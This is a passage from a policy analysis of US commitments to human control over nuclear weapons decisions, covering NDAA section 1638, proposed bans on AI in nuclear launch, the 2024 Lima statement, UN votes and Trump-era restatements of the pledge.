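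The sentence also does not cover execution, so it would not require people to authenticate a leader's order, send it or turn the keys. It also leaves out decisions to stop using nuclear weapons, which the Review expressly covers.

Even when applied only to the decision, "human control" is looser than the Review's "in the loop" and could describe several arrangements. A government might argue that even the system Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019 would qualify, because the leader would have approved its responses in advance. Most people would probably not call that human control, but the two leaders published no definition that would settle the question.

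The Lima wording is broader in one respect. The Review refers to decisions "by the President", whereas the Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, whoever makes it. The need for human control would still apply if a leader delegated the decision to a military commander.

News reports sometimes blurred these differences. Liang, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Biden and Xi had "renewed their commitment to the human-in-the-loop principle". The White House's sentence does not use that phrase, and Sullivan said the two countries had never made such a statement before.

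The narrower Lima statement left the American pledge intact, because the 2022 Review and the October framework still covered both informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries therefore had different commitments. American officials could cite the Lima sentence if China automated the final decision, but not if it automated the warning that led to it.

### A useful first step, or a free one?

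Reactions at the time were mostly favorable. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) called the statement "a big victory" for Biden. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the American readout largely repeated the one from Woodside, with the nuclear sentence as the notable exception. Those who saw the statement as a first step could also point out that Xi had made it personally. Later American negotiators would not have to start by asking whether China accepted the principle.

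However, neither side seems to have given up anything it wanted to do. The United States already had a stricter policy. Some of its own officials had found the idea of such a pledge odd in 2021, and Sullivan saw no imminent danger. Kahn's remark about an easy win, ten months before Lima, also suggests that the pledge required little sacrifice, although she meant it as a reason to seek a commitment. The statement also had no means of verification. Neither country could inspect the other's command system to see whether people were still making the decision.

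The argument that the two countries gave up nothing by making the statement is stronger for the United States than for China. China held out for months, which would be strange if it had seen no drawback to agreeing. But even if it had no plan to automate a launch, it may have been wary of discussing its nuclear forces with Washington or of endorsing a principle the United States had written. Its eventual agreement therefore shows some diplomatic movement, but is poor evidence that the statement stopped China from building anything.

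The usefulness of this first step depended on what the two governments did next. Sullivan said he was "not projecting that there will be further steps" and that this would be partly up to China. Biden had nine weeks left in office, and when asked whether the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said he had received no assurances.

Other governments had done little more. In *Advancing governance at the nexus*, published in March 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found no governance framework devoted solely to AI and nuclear weapons. States had dealt with the subject only as part of wider efforts on one or the other. By July 2026, the Arms Control Association still knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce human control.

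## What Congress has put into law since December 2024

Five weeks after Biden and Xi met in Lima, Biden signed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2025, part of a yearly series of laws that set defense policy and authorize military spending. Section 1638 deals with AI and nuclear weapons. Before the act, the promise of human control had rested on documents that a president could replace without asking Congress.

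### What section 1638 protects

The section has two parts, both reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The first part is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion that creates no duties. In it, Congress says AI could help secure strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and so reduce the risk of collateral damage, and model how weapons work as part of maintaining the stockpile. Congress adds that particular care "must" go into keeping these tools from making the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

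The second part states "the policy of the United States", and there the verb is weaker. The use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through any of these:

- "the functionality of weapons systems", meaning whether a weapon works as its designers intended;
- "the validation of communications from command authorities", which includes the checks that launch crews make on an incoming order;
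- "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

A positive human action is a deliberate act by a person that is necessary to carry out a nuclear order, such as an officer turning a key in a missile launch center. Section 1638 does not define the term or specify how many people must act or at which step.

The 2022 pledge covers both informing and executing the president's decisions, but section 1638 protects only human actions that are part of executing them. Software could judge that an attack was real and recommend a response, with no officer checking either, without affecting any of those actions. Congress named early warning as a promising use for AI. It also assumed that the president makes the decision and did not separately require that a person make it. The automated system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019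 would therefore conflict with section 1638 only at the last stage, when the software directed the forces by itself.

### Why "should" is weaker than a ban

Some supporters described the section in stronger terms than its wording allows. Encode, an advocacy group that worked on the section with both armed services committees, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making. Encode also called it the country's first policy on AI in NC3, the nuclear command system, although the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and the White House framework of October 2024 both came earlier. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes the section as directing that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", a phrase that is not in the law.

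Section 1638 names no agency, forbids no act and sets no penalty, so it does not give others a clear way to recognize a violation, as a prohibition would. What counts as "compromise" is also a matter of judgment. If the Pentagon bought software to check launch messages, its lawyers could argue that the software made validation more reliable, and critics would find little in the section to rebut them.

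Probably no one could enforce section 1638 in court. It is a statement of policy, which American judges generally use to interpret the rest of a law rather than treat as a command. A plaintiff would also have to show that they were personally harmed, probably by a secret program. Enforcement therefore falls to Congress, which can question officials and refuse to fund a system it dislikes. But section 1638 requires no briefings or reports, so the committees would have to find out about the system some other way.

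Congress has written stricter rules for other nuclear programs, and Section 1638 contains nothing comparable. The Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes how Congress added to the permanent US Code a program to develop new or modified warheads in five years instead of the usual 10 to 15. The article also describes stricter and more detailed reporting requirements for several nuclear modernization programs, and interprets them as a sign that Congress did not trust the departments in charge to carry out those programs.

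A statement of policy may still be enough for some purposes. A Pentagon lawyer who objects to a proposed system can cite the section, and a senator can ask a nominee whether he accepts it. The section also has no expiry date, so it remained law when the administration changed a month later.

### The 2023 bill that would have cut off the money

Members of Congress had already proposed a stricter measure, a ban, in 2023. Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, sought it in the House. The American Institute of Physics tracking page *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) dates the House bill to April 26 and lists 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, on May 1 with Elizabeth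 Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders.

The bill would have barred federal spending, in any fiscal year, on using an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. It defined meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of "the time, location, and manner of use".

That definition is much more exact than anything in section 1638. Under it, a president who approved a set of responses in advance and left software to choose among them would have controlled neither the time nor the manner of use. Auditors could also have checked compliance with the spending ban. However, the ban applied only to autonomous weapons systems, which the Pentagon defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Software that only warns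 or advises is not a weapon, so the ban would not have covered most of the work of informing the president. The bill's findings quoted the full 2022 pledge, but its binding clause covered less.

The Senate bill never left the Armed Services Committee. BillTrack50's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) records it as dead on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended. Section 1638, which had become law less than two weeks earlier, kept the general principle but left out the bill's ban.

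### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, contains many AI provisions, both in a subtitle devoted to AI and elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, picks out five as especially important: a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models, isolated "sandboxes" for testing them, security rules for buying AI systems, and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. None of the five governs nuclear launch. The act could contain a minor nuclear clause that LawAI left out, but Congress does not appear to have turned section 1638 into a prohibition.

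Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March 2026. It would bar the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". It would also restrict AI surveillance of people in the United States and the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The secretary of defense could waive the limits on autonomous weapons for a year at a time, but not the nuclear ban.

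*Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, describes the nuclear clause as a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The bill's wording is less clear. If software made the decision to launch and officers then turned the keys, a lawyer could argue that people had executed the launch and nobody had broken the rule.

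Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further on June 2 with her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would forbid the department to use AI either to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to execute a launch. The bill would also regulate "high-consequence" uses of AI, which it defines to include any use relating to NC3. Before the department deployed such a system, an official of under secretary rank or higher would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and a legal review. The department would have to identify a person accountable for the system with the "practical ability" to override it. It would also have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before deployment, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances.

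The drafting is flawed because the list of uses that the secretary must designate as high-consequence includes nuclear target selection and launch, which the bill already bans, but omits the rest of NC3. The approval rules might therefore not cover warning software unless the secretary chose to designate it. Even so, of the bills described here, Gillibrand's comes closest to covering the part of the pledge about informing nuclear decisions. No other lawmaker had signed on to the bill when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), and her office planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the fiscal 2027 NDAA.

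The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of that act on June 10. The draft would prohibit using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A week earlier, Slotkin had told reporters that she expected the committee's starting text to include her own limits, and that this would show agreement between the parties (NOTUS, *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). The committee's Republican majority accepted a nuclear ban, but the text came largely from a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft does not include Gillibrand's ban on AI for nuclear targeting.

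The committee's clause would ban AI from deciding to launch but leaves execution to the softer language of section 1638. Slotkin's would ban AI from executing a launch but does not mention the decision to launch. The committee's clause also covers only a decision to *initiate* a launch, whereas the 2022 pledge also covers decisions to end nuclear use.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft bill included a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Liang found that this section gave the Pentagon more freedom than the Senate text did to decide the new policy.

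### Where the fiscal 2027 act stands

The fate of the nuclear clause has depended mostly on disputes unrelated to AI. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, but on July 14 a motion to begin debate in the full Senate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Democrats blocked the bill because they objected to Trump's war in Iran, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. House Republicans arranged to attach a contested voter-identification bill to the defense bill before sending it to the Senate.

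On July 27, Senate leaders moved again to take up their defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). As of October 15, the House had passed its bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged Congress to include safeguards in the final act.

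| Measure | Rule on AI and nuclear weapons | Part of the pledge it reaches | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 act | AI "should not compromise" safeguards, including human action in carrying out orders | Executing | Law since December 2024 |
| Block Nuclear Launch bill, 2023 | No money for launch or targeting by autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | Executing, and targeting | Died January 3, 2025 |
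| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | No AI to execute a launch or detonation | Executing | Introduced March 2026, not enacted |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | No AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch; approval rules for high-consequence uses | Executing and some informing | Introduced June 2026, not enacted |
| Senate fiscal 2027 bill | No AI for a decision to initiate a launch or detonation | The decision itself | Awaiting a Senate vote in mid-October 2026 |
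| House fiscal 2027 bill | The Pentagon must update its own policy on autonomy and AI | Left to the Pentagon | Passed the House July 22, 2026 |

A late act would not be unusual. According to the Congressional Research Service, defense authorization acts since fiscal 1977 have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began, and the last two became law in December. Any fiscal 2027 or free-standing bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

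### Whether a statutory ban would be worth having

Slotkin argues that Congress has failed to give the military any rules. "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law," she said at an Armed Services Committee hearing, and she blamed both parties (Newswav). Her claim was slightly exaggerated for nuclear weapons, since section 1638 was already in force. But that section forbids nothing, so her complaint mostly holds.

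Two events in 2026 strengthened the case for a rule that would outlast an administration. In January, Liang reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under such contracts, a company's own restrictions no longer apply, and the law becomes the main outside limit on what the Pentagon can do. In June, Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. Neither step withdrew the nuclear pledge, but both show how quickly the executive branch can change its own rules. Slotkin's bill ties its limits on other autonomous weapons to the directive "dated January 25, 2023", so a later rewrite would not loosen them.

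A ban on software deciding to launch would normally protect the president's authority, because it would keep the decision with him. The objection that a ban would intrude on his powers as commander in chief applies if he wants to authorize an automatic response, perhaps in case an attack kills him. The Senate committee's clause would forbid that, and his lawyers could call it unconstitutional, though the Constitution also gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. Courts have never had to settle such a case. The risk seems tolerable, because no recent administration has said it wants such an arrangement.

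A ban could also block useful automation, depending on its wording. Slotkin and Gillibrand both use the definition of AI in a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Some older, rule-based software could fit that definition. A ban on AI in "the execution of launching" might therefore raise doubts about whether the military could use programs that help route or check a launch order. Gillibrand's ban on target selection could also cover planning tools, although Congress said in section 1638 that AI might improve planning and reduce collateral damage. Her bill does protect the use of AI to defend military networks and weapons from cyberattack. The Senate committee's clause largely avoids the problem because it covers only the decision to launch.

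Slotkin's proposed law is meant to bind future officials, who may disagree with its limits, so the Pentagon's reply that it already complied with them is a weak argument that the law would add nothing. A critic named González makes a stronger objection in *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, calling it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI. The nuclear bans support his point, since they mostly cover steps that the government says it has no wish to automate. They still allow it to use AI to sort warnings and draft options, where AI is more likely to affect what a president decides.

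The Senate committee's general rules on testing, human supervision and recording failures might cover some of that software, depending on which systems the final act includes. The Pentagon office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to Liang. Gillibrand's approval and notification rules would add the most to existing policy, because they would let the department use AI for warning and advice while requiring it to tell Congress what it had deployed and who could override it. Her bill had no cosponsors when she announced it.

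## What was said and left unsaid, January 2025 to April 2026

When Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, he inherited the 2022 pledge, the October 2024 framework, section 1638 and the Lima statement. Over the next 13 months his officials affirmed human control at least three times, in different words each time. He later ended the framework without mentioning nuclear weapons.

### The end of the October 2024 framework

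The framework accompanied NSM-25, a Biden memorandum. In January 2025, *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025) pointed out that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day. He left it in place for more than 16 months. The nuclear prohibition therefore stayed in force throughout 2025, though the public could not know whether anyone enforced it.

Trump replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it together with "associated guidance", a phrase that almost certainly covers the framework but does not name it. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum offers no comparable framework of prohibited uses and safeguards.

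The ban on removing a human from nuclear decisions ended along with the other rules, including the extra safeguards for "high-impact" systems and the requirement to label intelligence reports based solely on AI.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies the change by saying that NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dependent on single vendors. Neither complaint has much to do with keeping people involved in nuclear decisions. The nuclear ban probably disappeared because it was part of a document the administration disliked for other reasons. In 2024, according to MeriTalk, a Biden official had argued that such bans help adoption because agencies experiment less when they do not know what is allowed.

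The new memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Under this definition, a person supervises the system ("on the loop") but need not approve its actions beforehand ("in the loop"). A program that alerted the president to an attack without human review could meet the definition if an officer could correct the alert afterward.

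Other parts of the text favor human authority. Trump ordered that AI systems respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a succession of "individuals". A government lawyer could cite that definition against any plan to let software order a nuclear strike. The definition would be less useful against software that only warns or advises, because such software gives no orders.

Trump also called for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex on sensitive issues, both within 90 days, by early September 2026. Either could contain a new nuclear rule. If the rule were only in the annex, American agencies would have to obey it, but it could not reassure foreign governments because they could not read it.

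The memorandum did not change the 2022 pledge. It does not mention nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon had published the pledge two years before NSM-25 was issued. But from June 2026, there was no longer a public White House order supporting the pledge.

### What the strategy documents emphasize

Between July 2025 and January 2026, the administration issued four documents that could have repeated the pledge: an AI Action Plan, a National Security Strategy, a National Defense Strategy and an AI strategy for the Pentagon. Published accounts of them mention no commitment to human control of nuclear weapons use. A summary can easily leave out a single sentence, so these accounts are weaker evidence of an omission than the full texts would be.

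The White House summarizes the July 2025 Action Plan under three headings: faster innovation, American AI infrastructure and international AI diplomacy. The third would have been a natural place to build on the Lima statement. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy concerned speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the military to embrace AI as though the country were at war, according to a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

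The other two documents do discuss nuclear weapons, and both call for a strong and modern deterrent. The National Defense Strategy adds that the United States will modernize and adapt its forces with attention to "deterrence and escalation management" and will never be left open to nuclear blackmail. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, examined both documents in *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*. CSIS considers the reference to escalation management a notable departure, because even the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not use the term explicitly.

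Escalation management means controlling how far a war grows once it has started, if necessary with limited nuclear strikes. Under this strategy, a president might have to decide several times whether to use another weapon or stop. The 2022 pledge mentions decisions to stop, which the Lima sentence does not, and this difference would matter more in the kind of war the new strategy is meant for.

CSIS suggested that the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states might jointly commit to keeping a human in the loop. It did not attribute the idea to the administration, and it warned that Russia or China had usually spoiled similar efforts before.

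### What two STRATCOM commanders told the Senate

The fullest affirmation of the pledge came from General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, in a written statement to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on March 26, 2025, two months after the inauguration. *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025) repeated the 2022 sentence word for word, including "in all cases", "informing and executing" and "initiate and terminate". Cotton presented it as what "the United States will" do, not just as his own command's practice.

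A STRATCOM commander cannot make national policy, and Cotton had held the post under Biden, so he may have carried the sentence over. Still, the Pentagon normally reviews such statements before they go to Congress, and nobody there seems to have thought the old wording was out of date.

For Cotton, the pledge was partly a condition that made more AI acceptable. He put it at the end of a passage promoting AI, where he wrote that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. He had also linked the two ideas in October 2024, when he called for a human decision in the loop "to maximize the adoption" of AI tools, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*.

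Cotton also reported that STRATCOM had published three documents in the past year on requirements for the next generation of NC3, and expected to publish six more in fiscal 2025. He listed their subjects as interoperability, adaptability and assured control under all conditions. Requirements like these are one way a public promise can affect what engineers build, but a system could meet all three goals with or without an officer checking each warning.

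His deputy, Vice Admiral Richard Correll, was the nominee to succeed him that autumn. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked whether the president should be the sole authority to authorize and end the use of nuclear weapons, and Correll answered "Yes." The question came from a debate about whether other people should share the president's power. His answer would also rule out a machine making the decision, but it doesn't address how the president learns of an attack or how the forces carry out an order.

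The committee asked Correll 11 questions about NC3, covering organization, staffing, buying equipment and cybersecurity. None was about AI or the role of people in nuclear decisions, so the senators are partly responsible for the absence of both topics from his answers. Correll did promise to explore "all possible technologies" to keep the network reliable. He also favored adding data from non-traditional sensors to the missile-warning system, which he expected to make warnings more accurate. Crews would also have more data to sort in the same few minutes, giving them more reason to rely on software.

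Other officers used looser language. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons and that people must be "in or at least on the loop". The phrase "on the loop" is weaker than the pledge.

### A vote against the UN resolution, and a restatement of the pledge

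On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*).

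The UN General Assembly's legally non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, people keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies affirming this and ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also asked those states to tell other governments, where national security allowed, how they were carrying out the policies.

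The United States voted against a resolution on human control of nuclear weapons, but the explanation for the vote suggests that it still supports such control. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), submitted on behalf of all three Western nuclear powers, objects only that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In it, the three governments "reiterate" their long-standing commitment to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

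That sentence comes from the joint paper of 2022 and keeps both halves of the pledge. The United States' own *Explanation of vote* (2025) does not discuss the AI resolution but refers readers to the joint statement "with our British and French allies". The Trump administration had therefore endorsed the full wording nine months after taking office. This carries more weight than a commander's testimony because it was a formal government position addressed to other states.

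Their stated objection is understandable but weak. The resolution acknowledges that AI could help with disarmament, for example by improving verification, but it mentions no benefit inside a command system, such as better early warning. The three governments could have abstained over that omission, as China did. RSIS, a graduate school of international studies in Singapore, suggests that the nuclear powers also wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about how they run their forces. The wording supports this suggestion, since the members demanded human control over entire command systems, whereas the American pledge covers only "critical" actions.

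All nine nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution or abstained. Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before it went to the General Assembly. RSIS reports that India and Pakistan abstained, and that Pakistan complained that the text ignored risks from AI outside command systems. Britain and France had not changed their policies and voted the same way as the United States, so the vote is poor evidence that US policy had changed.

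The US vote on a second resolution that session is better evidence of a change, though in a different policy. The resolution dealt with military AI in general and arranged three days of talks in 2026. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but now joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing this one. Britain and France did not oppose it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. The administration was objecting to international rules on AI, and human control of nuclear weapons was only one of many subjects involved.

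The UN General Assembly's nuclear resolution credited the United States and China with the short Lima statement, and only France and Britain with the fuller promise, which also covers informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the United States had joined the fuller promise in 2022 and had just repeated it. A diplomat who relied on the resolution could conclude that the United States had promised no more than China.

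### The summit in Spain

The third REAIM summit on military AI took place in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026. The United States, which had supported the Seoul blueprint, did not endorse the outcome document, "Pathways to Action", and neither did China. According to RSIS (2026), this was the first outcome document from these summits that neither country supported.

Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed the declaration there, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. Three of them, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. The declaration's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security permits.

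Washington's absence was unsurprising, since Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* had predicted that the United States would not drive the discussions as it had at earlier summits. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites delegates who said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. That may explain the smaller number of signatures, but it is not the US government's own explanation of its decision.

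The refusal fits the objection to global governance that the United States had raised at the UN. In refusing, the United States did not withdraw its support for the Seoul text, and the principles that Reuters reported do not single out nuclear weapons. But the refusal meant a missed chance to get more nuclear-armed states to support the Seoul wording on nuclear decisions.

### A hypothetical missile attack

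The Pentagon's clearest public statement on the subject came out of its dispute in early 2026 with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over limits on military use of the company's technology. In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and that Anthropic's models could stop them. Michael asked whether the company would refuse to help because it prohibits the models' use with autonomous weapons.

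The two sides disagree about what Amodei answered. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration, who said he told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of the company's proposed contract had allowed missile defense. Amodei again offered to allow it when he met Hegseth on February 24.

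Other accounts differ. A defense official told The Washington Post that the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and that the meeting took place in January. Michael himself later described the scenario on a podcast as having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, SecurityWeek reported. He argued that a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at, and said this was why the military needed AI for Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defense system.

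In all three accounts, the question is whether AI may help shoot down incoming missiles. The pledge concerns the use of American nuclear weapons, so a non-nuclear interceptor could fire automatically without breaking the pledge. The Pentagon and Anthropic both said they accepted AI in missile defense, and in these accounts neither proposed letting software decide whether to retaliate.

Missile defense and retaliation are harder to separate in an actual attack, because both start with the judgment that missiles are on their way. If software made that judgment in 90 seconds and launched interceptors, the president would soon hear that American defenses were already firing. He might take this as confirmation of the attack, although it would come from the same software and not from an independent source. Automating missile defense could therefore affect the information the president uses to make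 a nuclear decision, even if the decision itself were not automated.

When The Post asked the Pentagon about that decision, a senior defense official replied that it "remains the Department's policy" to have "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official added that no policy under consideration would give the decision to AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

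| Statement | Role of people | Informing the decision | Executing it | Stopping nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton's testimony, March 2025 | "In the loop" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint explanation with Britain and France, October 2025 | "Control and involvement" | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Senior defense official, February 2026 | "In the loop" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The February statement keeps the Review's strict phrase "in the loop" but applies it only to the decision, a scope close to that of the Lima sentence. The wording may not have been deliberate. The newspaper had summarized the earlier promises as requiring human involvement in all decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the official may have answered in the same terms. A government would also be unlikely to redefine its nuclear policy in a short reply to a journalist.

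The omission still matters because AI is most likely to affect the part the official left out. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, told the Post that having a person in the decision-making loop was not enough, and asked how far AI would influence that person. The 2022 pledge partly addresses this by requiring that people be involved in informing the president, but the February statement does not address it.

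### Unchanged by default, or allowed to lapse?

The administration could keep the pledge without repeating it. When officials did repeat it, they described it as continuing. The joint explanation "reiterates" the commitment, and the senior official said that the policy "remains".

CSIS noted that the National Defense Strategy contained no explicit promise to protect allies with American nuclear weapons, one of the oldest and most important commitments in US defense policy. Yet Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a meeting of NATO defense ministers that the United States would continue to provide that protection. Since the strategy omitted such a major commitment without ending it, its apparent silence on human control is weak evidence that the United States has dropped that pledge. The pledge had appeared in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a more specialized document, and Air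 & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Pentagon had no plans to produce another.

But a commitment can also lapse without an announcement. Officials may stop writing it into requirements, nominees may not have to answer questions about it, and a later government may find that nobody remembers what it covered. The end of the framework is the best evidence that this was happening. Most of the administration's documents merely left the commitment out, but in June 2026 the administration removed a rule that was already in force and did not publicly replace it in the new memorandum. The effect on a Pentagon official looking for a current White House prohibition was the same whether or not the drafters thought about the nuclear clause.

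The US refusals at the UN and at the summit in Spain are weak evidence that the pledge has lapsed. Britain and France also voted against the UN resolution, and the summit covered military AI as a whole. The shorter wording used in February 2026 is more worrying, but it came from one unnamed official, and the government had used the full wording less than four months earlier.

On balance, the record up to April 2026 suggests that the pledge remained in place. Three statements affirmed it within 11 months, which would be unlikely if the administration had decided to drop it, and nobody in the administration argued against it. The evidence is strongest for the decision to use nuclear weapons, which all three statements cover. It is weaker for the work of the people who check warnings and brief the president, which the joint explanation of October 2025 covers but the Pentagon's own statement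 four months later does not.

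## The pledge restated without a new Nuclear Posture Review, March to December 2026

On March 3, 2026, Senator Deb Fischer asked Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, whether he planned a nuclear posture review. Colby said he did not expect to do a "formal" one and that "the declaratory policy and so forth from the first Trump term was very good", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, *To Receive an Update on the National Defense Strategy* (2026).

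Colby told Fischer that the department had put the main nuclear points into the National Defense Strategy and would follow it with a deeper review "at the classified level". He thought most of the nuclear force's problems were about execution and money rather than strategy. The committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, had opened the hearing by complaining that the defense strategy was "nearly silent on the role of nuclear weapons". Colby's answer meant that the administration was not going to publish a successor to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which contained the pledge, so evidence of whether the pledge still held would have to come from other sources.

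### What the decision left of the 2022 text

Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, writes that the last two Reviews differed on declaratory policy, which is what a government announces about when it might use nuclear weapons. The 2018 Review included "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" among the extreme circumstances in which the United States might consider nuclear use. The Biden administration did not fully reject that position but spoke of a "narrow range" of such attacks. Colby seemed to prefer the 2018 wording.

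Human control is a separate subject because it concerns how a president reaches a decision and how the forces carry it out, whatever the circumstances. Read strictly, Colby's remark did not apply to the pledge, but "and so forth" could include almost anything. The 2018 Review appears to have had no equivalent promise, so an official who treated the first-term documents as the whole of current policy would not find a commitment to human control in them.

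Colby did not withdraw the 2022 Review, which remains the most recent one. The Biden administration drew on it when updating the president's guidance on nuclear employment in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). That guidance is secret, but if it includes the pledge, officers would have to follow the pledge until a president changed the guidance, even if officials stopped using the Review.

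### A new sentence for the treaty's members

About eight weeks after the hearing, the administration restated the pledge in its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference. In the text quoted by the Arms Control Association, the United States promised to "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'". The promise covers "informing and executing the President's decisions to initiate or terminate" the use of nuclear weapons.

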